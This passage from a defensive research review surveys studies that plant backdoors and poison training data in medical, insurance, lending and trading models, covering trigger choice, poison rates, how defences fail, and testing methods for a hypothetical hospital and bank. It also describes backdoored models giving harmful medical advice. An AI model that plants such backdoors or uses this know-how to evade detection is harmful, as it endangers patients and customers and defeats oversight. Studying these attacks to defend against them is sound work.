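A third attack used the name of an invented social media platform as a trigger to make the model classify people addicted to social media as psychologically healthy. It worked on 94.6% to 100% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 90% to 92%. The comparison with the fever trigger is loose because the two attacks used different datasets, but it fits the earlier finding that honest examples containing the trigger weaken a backdoor. Honest training data includes many fevers but no mention of an invented platform. In this respect, a rarely used drug like Tarvexil is more like the platform than the fever.

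The referral attack is the most realistic of these because the financial motive is obvious and the payload is hard to call an error. A patient who complains of blurred vision may well need an eye clinic, so naming one looks helpful. Afane and colleagues used a dataset of about 10,000 conversations between patients and doctors. If they trained on all of it, a poisoning rate of 5% to 10% means about 500 to 1,000 poisoned conversations, which is at the upper end of what backdoors in general models have needed. They tested seven open models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack success rate was 100% for two, between 68% and 90% for four others, and 31% for GPT2-medium.

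The paper's main results for this attack don't include a false activation rate, so it isn't clear how often the chatbot also recommended the clinic to people with a sore knee. The reported success rates are also inconsistent, since the paper's discussion of how success varies with the amount of poison gives peaks of 46% for the referral attack and 82% for the fever attack, well below several of the results above. I trust the finding that ordinary medical words can work as triggers more than any of the exact rates.

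 There is no reason to doubt the basic result, since three different attacks worked on several models each.

SCOUT is the most relevant medical study for a hospital that trains its own models, because the attacker in its tests only needs to alter the fine-tuning data, which a contractor or staff member could do. However, its poison rates of 5% to 10% are high. For the hospital's 20,000 notes, they would mean 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned notes, while only 20 notes mention Tarvexil and 400 mention the common drug.

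The main tests used LoRA, a popular method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points but also made the backdoors more effective. A hospital that switches to full fine-tuning for better accuracy could therefore become easier to attack.

### A marker on a chest X-ray

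In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in open models that describe images. In their medical test, the trigger was the letter that marks the patient's left side on an X-ray. The payload was a sentence recommending an invented medicine, added to the end of the description. They trained the model on 2,000 public chest X-rays with descriptions written by GPT-4, and tested it on 50 others. The sentence appeared in the descriptions of 98% of the images with the marker and 2% of those without it. A model without the backdoor never produced it.

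The 2% false activation rate comes from one image out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11% (95% confidence interval). A larger problem for the attacker is that side markers are routine on chest X-rays. In a working radiology department, the backdoor would fire on a large share of the images, and staff would keep seeing the same odd sentence.

The attacker here controls all of the training and then publishes the model or sells access to it. Even so, the backdoor needed a fair amount of data. In tests on ordinary photographs, a model trained on 500 images added the payload to 68% of triggered images but also to 65% of clean ones, which any tester would notice. With 1,000 images, the rates were 96% and 0%.

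Further training on 500 clean photographs completely erased a backdoor that added a sentence. Yuan and colleagues point out that general models need extra medical training before they are useful for diagnosis, and that training might well erase the X-ray backdoor too. A backdoor that swapped one word for another still worked 87% of the time after training on 2,000 clean photographs. This kind would be more dangerous in a radiology report, where changing one word can reverse a finding. The researchers tested it on traffic lights, where it changed "red" to "green" for all 50 test images, but they did not test it on X-rays.

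### Harmful advice for every patient

The *Nature Communications* study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used much larger models. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, then used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The poisoned answers advised patients against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered unnecessary scans. The table compares models fine-tuned on clean answers with models fine-tuned on poisoned ones.

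| Model | Recommends the vaccine, clean → poisoned | Suggests the dangerous drug pair, clean → poisoned | Orders an ultrasound, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

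The paper's introduction describes backdoors with secret triggers, but the experiment didn't include one. The poisoned models gave harmful advice about patients in general, so a pharmacist who tried a few ordinary cases would see the problem.

However, rewording the requests reduced the attack success rate by an average of 43% for the poisoned GPT-4o and 17% for Llama-3.3. The models had apparently linked the harmful answers partly to the exact wording of the request, which was the same throughout training. An attacker can avoid this by varying the wording during training, which almost eliminated the drop for Llama-3.3 and reduced it to 10% for GPT-4o.

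The attack also needed far more poisoned data than a backdoor does. The harmful advice became more common as the poisoned share of the training data rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. This is probably because the clean and poisoned examples contained the same kinds of notes and the same questions, with no trigger to distinguish them.

Medical test scores were a poor guide to the damage. The GPT-4o model trained to advise against vaccination scored 78.9% on MedQA, which uses medical licensing exam questions, compared with 81.9% for its clean counterpart. The largest gap was on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. The model trained to prescribe the dangerous drug pair scored 61.2%, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart. Yang and colleagues call such differences negligible. The PubMedQA gap looks too large to be chance,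 but another clean model scored 61.6% on the same test. A hospital with only the poisoned model would therefore have had no reason to suspect it.

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8%. A hospital therefore can't conclude that someone has tampered with a model just because it rarely recommends a vaccine.

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a model and distributes it, so their study, too, is about the risk from model suppliers. An attacker who can write the hidden instructions that a product adds to each request doesn't need to train anything. Such instructions cut the rate at which GPT-4o recommended vaccines from 88.1% to 6.5%.

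The study matters for the hospital case mainly because it shows large models giving dangerous advice about realistic patients, with convincing reasons. Some of the poisoned answers recommended ibuprofen for people with kidney disease. The models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published articles, so the effect wasn't limited to one hospital's notes.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining

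In the *Nature Medicine* study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They replaced some of the text in The Pile, a widely used public dataset, with false medical articles written by AI, then trained models with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements.

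For vaccine misinformation, 1 million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a news account reposted by Kowatek, reports that more than 7% of answers were harmful at this level, and more than 10% with ten times as much poison. The 4.8% is an increase and the other figures are shares of all answers, so they aren't directly comparable. Most answers were not harmful, but the harmful ones could reach many people if the model is widely used.

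According to the paper's supplementary information, 50,000 false articles averaging 600 tokens each cost under $100. The researchers estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that the number of false articles must grow in proportion to the dataset, which is plausible for untriggered poisoning because honest articles on the subject contradict the false ones. As in most such experiments, the researchers put the articles into the dataset themselves.

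Their count of medical terms in The Pile is also relevant to the Tarvexil case. Most of the terms appeared in PubMed research articles and abstracts, which outsiders can't easily alter, though a significant share came from web pages. Names of specific medicines were among the rarest terms, while depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most common. An attacker who spreads false claims about one drug therefore has fewer accurate passages to outweigh.

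The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes as unexpected. These benchmarks cover so many topics that few questions would involve a poisoned one. Models this small also probably score not much better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores have little room to drop. The researchers found the harm by reading hundreds of passages about the poisoned subjects.

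They also tried three ways to repair the models, and none significantly reduced the harm: telling a model to follow the best evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and training it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The comparisons were small and could have missed a modest improvement. The models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so a hospital can't use these results to judge how well a commercial developer's post-training would work.

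The models in this study had no trigger, and anyone who asked about a poisoned subject could get a harmful answer. The study is easily mistaken for evidence of a backdoor because a backdoor would also involve a tiny amount of poison and normal benchmark scores.

Loose use of the word "trigger" adds to the confusion. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) poisoned BioGPT, a small medical model. They had first trained some versions of it on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. Their "trigger word" is the word the attacker wants in the answer, such as the name of an unsuitable drug in place of Tylenol. It isn't a cue in the question, so this too is untriggered poisoning. The attack in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, which planted false medical facts by editing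 1.1% of a model's weights, is also untriggered.

### Where the figure of 100 to 500 samples comes from

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. They reviewed 41 security studies and ran no attacks themselves.

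The figure comes from a table that lists a clinical use for each type of model, such as radiology or clinical documentation. These are uses a hospital might have for the model, not what the original researchers tested. None of the main sources is a medical study. The source for clinical documentation is an experiment by Wan and colleagues on general language tasks. The source for radiology and pathology is the work by Gu and colleagues that began the field, and it used handwritten digits and traffic signs. According to the table, the evidence for radiology and pathology also included some unnamed medical imaging datasets.

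Two of the rows don't match their sources. One gives a figure for vision transformers, a type of image model Google researchers introduced in 2020, but cites a 2018 paper. Another lists 100 to 250 samples as enough to poison the human feedback used to train a clinical model, in datasets of up to 100,000. That could be as little as 0.1% of the data, but the row cites the study by Rando and Tramèr, whose general backdoor needed about 5%.

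As a rough guess, 100 to 500 examples is still reasonable, since backdoors have needed 50 to 1,000 when researchers fine-tuned general models. But a hospital shouldn't count it as separate medical confirmation of that range, particularly because Abtahi and colleagues rely on Souly and colleagues for the claim that dataset size doesn't matter.

The paper also describes eight attack scenarios. In the one closest to the Tarvexil case, an insider adds 100 to 200 poisoned examples to the clinical feedback used to adapt a model, so that it recommends certain drugs in certain situations. Abtahi and colleagues have medium confidence in five of the scenarios and low confidence in the other three. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement. A hospital can use the scenarios to list the people who handle its data, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

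### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments leave little doubt that a medical model can learn a backdoor. It is fairly safe to assume the same of large models, although the medical tests with ordinary words as triggers used small ones. Yang and colleagues planted harmful medical behaviour in GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B without a trigger, and work on general models suggests that adding a trigger reduces the amount of poisoned data needed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the newer Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models. Small models also matter because hospitals often fine-tune them to keep patient data on their own machines.

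None of these studies tested anything quite like the Tarvexil backdoor, which leaves information out of an otherwise good summary. Their payloads were a wrong label, an added sentence or bad advice. They also didn't measure how a backdoor triggered by one drug affects patients on a similar drug. Estimates of how much poisoned data such a backdoor would need still come from general models.

Another weakness is that BadCLM and the *Nature Communications* study both trained on notes from the same Boston hospital, and those notes are at least 14 years old. Other hospitals use different abbreviations, drugs and templates, so a trigger that is rare in one hospital's notes could be common in another's.

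The success rates also measure only the model's output. No clinician used the answers to treat a patient, even in a simulation, so the studies can't show how many errors clinicians would miss. A doctor would probably reject high blood pressure as the explanation for a fever, or look up a medicine with an unfamiliar name. A kidney result missing from a summary is harder to catch, because nothing in the summary looks wrong and the doctor would have to check the notes to find it.

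## Weighing the financial evidence

The most direct financial evidence comes from models that score tabular data, not from language models. Banks and insurers store each application or claim as a row, with a column for each fact, such as the customer's age or the make of the car. A scoring model takes a row as input and returns a number or label. The trigger for a backdoor in such a model is a value in one column or a combination of values in several.

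### Health claims and vehicle fraud

In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), Kühlem, Otten and colleagues attacked models trained on two public insurance datasets, one for health and one for vehicles. Several of the researchers work for the German insurer Debeka. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees and remains a popular method for data in tables. The health models predict how much a customer will claim, which an insurer could use to set the premium. The vehicle models label claims as fraudulent or legitimate.

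The researchers added false records to the training data, each containing the trigger and the answer an attacker would want. In one health test, the trigger was a combination of disease, city and job, and the attacker's desired answer was a low predicted claim. Some customers already match such a combination, so nobody has to insert the trigger into their records. Each test used either exact copies of one false record or varied records that shared only the trigger.

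| | Health claims | Vehicle fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine training records | 11,123 | 12,335 |
| False records added | Up to 30 | Up to 1,000 |
| Result with exact copies | All three triggers worked on both models | Most attacks needed at least 200 copies to change even the copied claim's label |
| Result with varied records | All three triggers worked on both models | No trigger worked on the trees, and only one had much effect on the network |
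| Change in overall accuracy | None noticeable | None noticeable |

On the health data, one false record halved the predicted claim for a customer with the same details. To check that the models had learned the trigger and not just that record, the researchers tested them on 20 other customers who shared the trigger but differed in most other ways. The median predicted claim for these customers also fell after a few false records.

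The vehicle attack came close to failing. The most successful trigger needed 40 exact copies of a claim to change the network's label for that claim, and more than 200 to work reliably on other claims. That trigger included a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data, and Kühlem and colleagues regard it as an exception. An attacker who added 1,000 false records would be adding one for every 12 genuine ones.

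The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The health data has fewer columns, and some of the influential ones contain rare values, so few honest records contradict a trigger that uses them. The health network also had 52,291 adjustable numbers against 701, which gave it more room to memorise an unusual combination. But when the researchers varied the size of the models, they saw a clear effect only in the decision trees, which became easier to attack as they grew more complex.

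They also point out that they had tuned the vehicle models to miss as little fraud as possible. The network caught 88 of 92 fraudulent test claims, but wrongly flagged 648 of 1,450 legitimate ones. In training, each fraudulent example counted 16 times as much as a legitimate one for the network, and about 60 times as much for the trees. This weighting probably weakened the attack, since every false record was labelled "legitimate". The health network, by contrast, was trained to minimise squared error, which would have given extra influence to a false record with a surprisingly low claim.

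The origin of the data is another reason for caution. The attack worked well only on the health dataset, and Kühlem and colleagues could not find out where that data came from. It may be less realistic than the vehicle data, which reportedly came from a real insurer.

They conclude that getting false records into the training data would probably be harder than designing them. They rate the risk from outsiders as relatively low for models that an insurer uses internally, but think any of these attacks could be fairly easy for an insider with access to the models and training data. A broker or local branch also has some access, because it routinely submits customer records. A broker who sells more policies when premiums are low has a reason to make some customers look cheap to insure, and can seek out customers who match the trigger. An ordinary applicant may not match it, and lying about age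 or city could invalidate the policy.

### Loans, card payments and bank customers

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, planted backdoors in models trained on loan records. They imagined the attacker as a loan applicant who changes one or a few details to look able to repay. They mainly tested transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on four datasets. In most tests the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time, with at most 3% of the training data poisoned. That can still be a lot of records, since 3% of their 589,000 loans is nearly 18,000.

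The amount of poisoned data needed depended on how unusual the trigger was. On a dataset about forest land, 37 poisoned records were enough when the trigger was an impossible value in one column, but a trigger combining three common values required poisoning up to 3% of the data. A bank can catch impossible values with a range check, but that check won't detect a combination of common ones.

Pleiter and colleagues also tested an attack that left every label correct and altered only the details of records that already had the outcome they wanted. On the loan data, this attack required about twice as much poisoned data. It matters in the Norbeck case because comparing the training data with the bank's accounts would not expose genuine approvals with altered details. However, the altered details in this experiment were impossible values, so a range check would have found them.

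The loan models were right only about two-thirds of the time even without poisoning. If a model that inaccurate approves a borrower who later defaults, the bank has no particular reason to suspect an attack.

The newer result comes from *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025). The attacker calculates the trigger in advance, as a set of changes that can affect any column and be applied to any record. The researchers poisoned 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of five datasets, including one of 284,807 card payments and one of 11,162 people a bank had contacted in a marketing campaign. With 1% poison, the attack on the marketing data worked on 85% to 99% of triggered records in seven of eight tests. The paper lists 10% for the eighth, which may be a misprint for 100%, the figure for that test at every higher poison rate.

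On the card payments, the attack's success rate was at least 99.7% in all eight tests with 1% poison. In half of those tests, the backdoor was meant to make payments look legitimate, but 99.8% of the payments in the dataset already are. The paper defines the success rate over all triggered records, not just fraudulent ones, so a model without a backdoor could score almost as high on these four tests. The other four, in which the backdoor was meant to make payments look fraudulent, are much better evidence that it worked. But a criminal would usually want to hide fraud, and the results provide little evidence that the backdoor can do that.

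The attacker did not need to know which model the victim would train. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the trigger on one model, and it worked on others, including one trained by Google's AutoML service, which gave no warning. On that service, with 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered marketing records and made the model classify every triggered card payment as fraudulent.

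Most defences did poorly. One of them, Spectral Signatures, looks for training records that produce unusual activity inside the model. In the 2023 study, it separated most poisoned records from clean ones until the researchers adapted the attack to evade it. It failed against CatBack in more than 75% of cases, even though the defender knew how much of the data was poisoned. Two other detection methods found nothing.

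Fine-pruning, which removes the less active parts of a network and then retrains it on clean data, had mixed results. On the card payments, it cut the attack's success rate to 0.15% for one model but only to 91% for another. General searches for unusual records did no better. In a test on census data, one search flagged 520 records but missed all 520 poisoned ones.

CatBack assumes an attacker who can see and alter the whole training set, as a data supplier might. With access to 10% of the data, the attack worked more than 99% of the time on card payments but only 52% to 83% of the time on the marketing data. Someone has to make the calculated changes to each new record, so a financial context alone does not trigger the backdoor. A loan applicant could change some columns, but the bank fills in others from its own records.

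If the bank used a scoring model, Norbeck's name could be a value in the seller column. Changing 60 refusals among 100,000 records would poison 0.06% of the data, far below the lowest rate in CatBack. The health-claims result suggests that a few dozen records can be enough when the trigger is rare. The vehicle-fraud result suggests that the same number could also have no effect, so the bank would have to test its own model.

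### Trading agents that act on false information

A trading agent is a language model that reads prices, news and social media and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Researchers have attacked such agents by changing the information, instructions or records they use, without changing the model's weights. Their results show what a corrupted decision could cost, but not that an attacker can plant a backdoor.

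*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one month of US share prices to agents that each started with $5,000. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" one followed a fixed sequence. The table shows their returns.

| What the attacker changed | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | About 1% |
| The agent's instructions | 0.9% | 0.6% |
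| The stored history of its trades | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| The holdings reported to it | 9.8% | −61.0% |

In the last attack, the adaptive agent kept buying a stock because its records always showed that it held none. The stock rose, so the mistake made money. The procedural agent's records always showed a holding, so it kept selling as the market rose and lost 61% of its money. The exact returns mean little because the test was short and ignored trading costs, but the loss shows how much damage a repeated error can do when nothing limits the size of the position. The paper lists model backdoors among the threats to trading agents but doesn't test one.

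Larger systems divide the work among several agents. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested one with analyst, researcher and trader agents, plus a risk manager agent that made the final decision. It traded Bitcoin and four large technology stocks over 61 days. When 10% of the news articles or social media posts came from the attacker, 19% to 30% of the targeted decisions changed. Tampering with the risk manager's input changed more than 95% of them.

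The median financial effect of a successful attack on the risk manager was zero on a $100,000 portfolio, because many of the changed decisions did not alter what the portfolio held. For example, an order to sell a stock has no effect if the portfolio doesn't own it. The average effect per attempt ranged from a loss of $60 to a gain of $40, depending on the type of attack. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to financial harm in trading. It would be a better guide in lending, where a wrong approval can lead the lender to pay out the whole loan.

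Having several agents vote helped only when the others disagreed with the attacker. When false news reached one of three analysts, attempts to force a sale succeeded 0.7% of the time, and attempts to force a purchase 44.2%. On many days another analyst already favoured buying, so one corrupted vote was enough for a majority.

Losses can be much larger when many agents react to the same information. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. Seven had public code, and none of these enforced a position limit or stop-loss (a rule that sells once losses reach a set level) outside the language model. None of the seven included code for placing real orders, so a firm that used one could build limits into the order-placing code it added.

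The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents whose decisions matched those of real language models. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run. Without an attacker, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects. A backdoor in a model that many firms use could also make their agents sell together, but the simulation didn't test this.

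A companion study, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), measured how easily one post can mislead a single agent. Across about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, fabricated news changed the decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text meant to override the agent's instructions. The study counted any change in the action or the number of shares, so 62% overstates how often an attacker would get the exact trade they wanted. On average, a successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in the attacker's chosen direction. Larger models were less affected by some kinds of false news, but invented facts still worked 93% of the time on GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better.

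The study explicitly excludes poisoning of training data, but it is relevant to the risk of a backdoor because it shows that an attacker may not need one. Posting a false story is much easier than getting poisoned examples into a model, and the attacker can choose the day. A backdoor is more useful against a firm that checks its news carefully, because the model could make the wrong trade even after reading a true story.

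### Financial triggers in language models

No published study appears to have trained a language model to misjudge a loan, an insurance claim or a trade whenever a financial term or company name appears. The closest experiments involve shopping. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) describes a shopping agent trained to favour Adidas when a user asks for sneakers. With a broader set of trigger words, including shirts and boots, the attack success rate was generally lower but stayed above 60%.

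In another experiment, BadAgent, a trigger on a web page made shopping agents buy a product the attacker had chosen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that BadAgent's attacks worked more than 85% of the time and usually survived further training on clean data. They needed no more than 500 poisoned examples, but in the main experiments those made up half of the fine-tuning data, and few attackers could replace half of a bank's loan files unnoticed.

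Other models have learned to recommend a brand, disparage OpenAI or prefer Boeing to Airbus. These results make a biased share recommendation seem feasible, but they are weaker evidence about credit decisions. In the brand experiment, Li and colleagues counted any answer that contained the brand's name as a success. A backdoor in the bank's model would have to make it recommend approval even when the application shows that the borrower can't afford the repayments. Nobody has measured how often a backdoor would override evidence like that, or how many poisoned loan files it would take.

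Financial models without backdoors also make mistakes that could look like an attacker's work. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested FinBERT, which rates financial text as positive or negative, by changing single words. In one example, FinBERT rated a headline about a 16% drop in earnings as negative, and still rated it as negative after "losses" replaced "earnings", although a drop in losses is good news. It had apparently learned to treat any drop as bad.

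### Profit, feedback and limits

Attackers have a more direct motive in lending and insurance than in medicine, because the money the victim loses usually goes to them. Norbeck would receive nearly $900,000 from the bank's 11 bad loans. A broker would earn commission on each underpriced policy, and a fraudster would collect the payment on a false claim. In medicine, a rival drugmaker would profit from the hospital backdoor only if doctors stopped prescribing Tarvexil, and an extortionist would have to reveal the attack to get paid.

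In trading, an attacker gains from the victim's loss only if they have taken a position in advance and the price then moves. The profit can be large. In 2013 a false post from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account briefly wiped an estimated $136 billion off the value of large US companies. But one agent with $20,000 can't noticeably move the price of Apple shares, so a backdoor would need to affect many agents, a very large fund or a stock that few people trade. The attacker also has to be ready when the trigger appears, which is hard if the trigger is a company name that is in the news every day.

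Attackers who target financial systems can often see whether the backdoor works. A loan applicant learns the bank's decision, so Norbeck could test the backdoor with one small application before sending more customers. An outsider who targets a hospital will probably never see the patient summaries and may not know whether the backdoor survived the model's last update.

The victim's feedback varies more. A trading firm knows its profit or loss every day, but random price movements can hide a bad decision. In their review, Wang and Saxena make this point about agents with poisoned memories, whose losses look like ordinary market noise. A bank may wait months for a borrower to default, and an insurer may never learn that a claim it paid was false. A hospital could find a missed kidney problem at the patient's next blood test, but staff might blame the illness or the drug and never check the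 summary.

Financial losses are easier to cap than harm to a patient. If the agent in the false-news study could have put only 10% of its funds into one stock, it would have invested at most $2,000 because of the attack, instead of $16,000. A rule that a loan officer must review every loan above $50,000 would cover all of Norbeck's $80,000 loans, but it wouldn't help if the officer was the cousin who planted the backdoor. Some firms also lack basic controls. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked a way to shut down an AI model quickly or a procedure for reporting its failures. A hospital can also require a second check, but it can't cap the damage from one missing result the way a dollar limit caps a financial loss.

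Financial records can also lead investigators to the attacker. Norbeck's name is on every loan it benefits from, and the bank knows which account received the money. A broker can be traced through its policies in the same way. This makes a long-running attack risky for anyone who profits under their own name, and the bank may recover some of its losses. A trader who bet on a falling share price is harder to pick out from everyone else who sold that day. Hospitals keep detailed records too, but a summary that omits a kidney result doesn't show who gained from the omission.

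## Testing a model before and during use

A hospital or bank will normally test a model on some of its own cases before using it. Whether this exposes a backdoor depends mostly on how many of those cases contain the trigger.

### What an ordinary validation set can reveal

Suppose testers pick n cases at random. If q is the share of cases that contain the trigger and a is the attack success rate, each case shows the payload with probability qa. The chance that at least one of the n cases shows it is

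P = 1 − (1 − qa)^n

If testers run 1,000 cases and the attack success rate is 0.9, a trigger that occurs in one case in 10,000 gives the payload about a 9% chance of appearing at least once. If the trigger occurs in 5% of cases, the payload is almost certain to appear, and the testers should see it about 45 times.

The combination of Tarvexil and a poor kidney result, which appears in one in 1,000 notes, falls between the two. If the backdoor works 95% of the time, a check of 500 random notes has a 38% chance of including an affected summary. The hospital would need to check about 3,150 notes to raise that chance to 95%.

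It can do much better by choosing notes by drug. If it uses 1,000 drugs and picks three notes for each, it has 3,000 notes to check. Testing the model on these would almost certainly reveal a backdoor triggered by any one of those drugs, even if the drug appears in only one of every 10,000 notes overall. With 3,000 random notes, the chance of detecting a backdoor triggered by a drug that rare is 25%.

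A reviewer who sees a wrong answer may still not recognise it as the result of a backdoor. Suppose the model also leaves out 2% of kidney results through ordinary mistakes. A random check of 1,000 notes will then contain about 20 omissions, and if Tarvexil causes one more, the reviewer has no reason to treat it differently. Sorting the errors by drug helps. With three notes per drug, ordinary mistakes would cause omissions in all three for only about eight drugs in a million. They would cause omissions in two of the three for about one drug in 1,000, so the hospital should test a drug with two omissions on more notes before suspecting an attack.

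The answers used to grade the model can be wrong too. If the bank sets aside a tenth of its 100,000 past applications for testing, that tenth will include about six of the 60 refusals that the loan officer changed to approvals. When the model approves those loans, the bank counts its answers as correct because they match the false records. Someone has to work out the right answers for the test cases independently of the training file.

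Standard benchmarks do little to reveal a backdoor. Das and colleagues poisoned the medical model BioGPT and found its answers extremely hard to distinguish from a clean model's on the usual measures. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean models with the same training. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%. They fell in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models trained to be negative. To notice such a shift, an organisation would need a clean version of its own fine-tuned model, which it rarely has.

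### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test, the tester changes one detail of a case and keeps the rest the same. The bank can take an application for a loan that the borrower plainly can't afford and run it twice, once with Norbeck as the seller and once with another dealer. The income and repayments are identical, so the recommendation should be too. Agarwal and colleagues used this design when they changed only the neighbourhood in mortgage applications.

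The hospital can do the same with drug names. It could take 20 notes with a poor kidney result and put each of its 1,000 drugs into each note. That makes 20,000 summaries, which is too many to read, but a simple program could check whether each one reports the result. If the backdoor works 95% of the time, about 19 of the 20 Tarvexil summaries would omit it. If later training had cut that rate to 7%, the test would still have a 77% chance of producing at least one omission, but one omission in 20 looks like an ordinary mistake. Models can also give different answers to the same input, so the tester should repeat any pair that differs.

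The closest measured result comes from a much larger search. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 words and word fragments to about 150 prompts, then ranked the words and fragments by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three automated methods that adjust the input step by step to provoke the behaviour never found the trigger.

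The researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew which behaviour to look for. Their search takes about 3.6 million model runs per test. A hospital has an advantage because its formulary (the drugs it uses) is a short list of plausible triggers.

A high score in such a search can be misleading. In one of the models, which sorted requests into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random words changed the label, so the trigger's top rank was uninformative. A model that unstable is unfit for use whether or not it has a backdoor, but the search can't show that anyone planted one.

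Testing similar names may or may not reveal a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. In the virtual prompt injection result, however, a bias against Biden hardly spread to Kamala Harris. The hospital should therefore test every drug by name, not just one from each class.

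Paired tests miss triggers that need several details at once. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair in 20 notes would take about 10 million summaries. Paired tests also work poorly when the trigger is a subject, such as dialysis. Swapping one drug for another in a dialysis note doesn't change the subject, and swapping the subject changes what a good summary should contain. Even swapping a drug can change what the summary should contain, because a kidney result matters more for some drugs than for others. Testers also won't find a trigger in a detail they didn't think to vary, such as the voice of the doctor who dictated the note.

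### Searching the training data for influential words

An organisation that trains its own model can also examine the data. SCOUT, the defence that Afane and colleagues tested against their medical attacks, looks for words that have an unusually strong effect on one label. It first trains a small temporary model on a balanced part of the data. For each training example with the label in question, it then removes one word at a time and records how far the model's score for that label falls:

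influence of a word = score with the word − score without it

SCOUT averages this over all the examples that contain the word. It then deletes every example that has that label and contains any of the highest-scoring words, and the organisation trains its real model on the rest. The extra work increased training time by 19% to 32%.

The SCOUT defence weakened the attacks considerably but did not stop them. It cut the success rate of the fever attack from 69–96% to 25–31%, and that of the social media attack from 95–100% to 25–44%. One of the seven chatbots stopped recommending the attacker's clinic, but the other six still recommended it for 23–52% of triggered inputs.

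Looking for influence works better here than looking for odd language. The fever attack still worked 51% to 73% of the time against ONION, an older defence that removes words that don't fit their sentence. But two other defences did slightly better than SCOUT on one of the three models.

SCOUT is better suited to the bank than to the hospital. The bank's model gives one of three recommendations, so the bank can run the analysis once for each. If Norbeck's name pushes applications strongly towards approval, SCOUT would delete all the approved Norbeck applications, including the 140 honest ones, a small loss among 100,000. The hospital's summaries have no label to score, so the hospital would first have to turn the task into a question with a fixed answer, such as whether the summary reports the kidney result. SCOUT also ignores words that appear in too few examples, and Tarvexil appears in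 only 20 of the hospital's training notes.

SCOUT's cut-off is a percentile, so it will list some words even when the data is clean, and many of those will be legitimate clues to the right answer. The list is therefore not evidence of an attack. It would be sensible to have someone read the examples containing each listed word before deleting them, and to put the suspicious names into paired tests.

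### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A hospital that downloads a fine-tuned model can often download the original too and examine what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The best method in the paper subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions in which the change pushes the model's internal signals. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of words that the change makes more or less likely. The tester needs no examples of the trigger and no training data.

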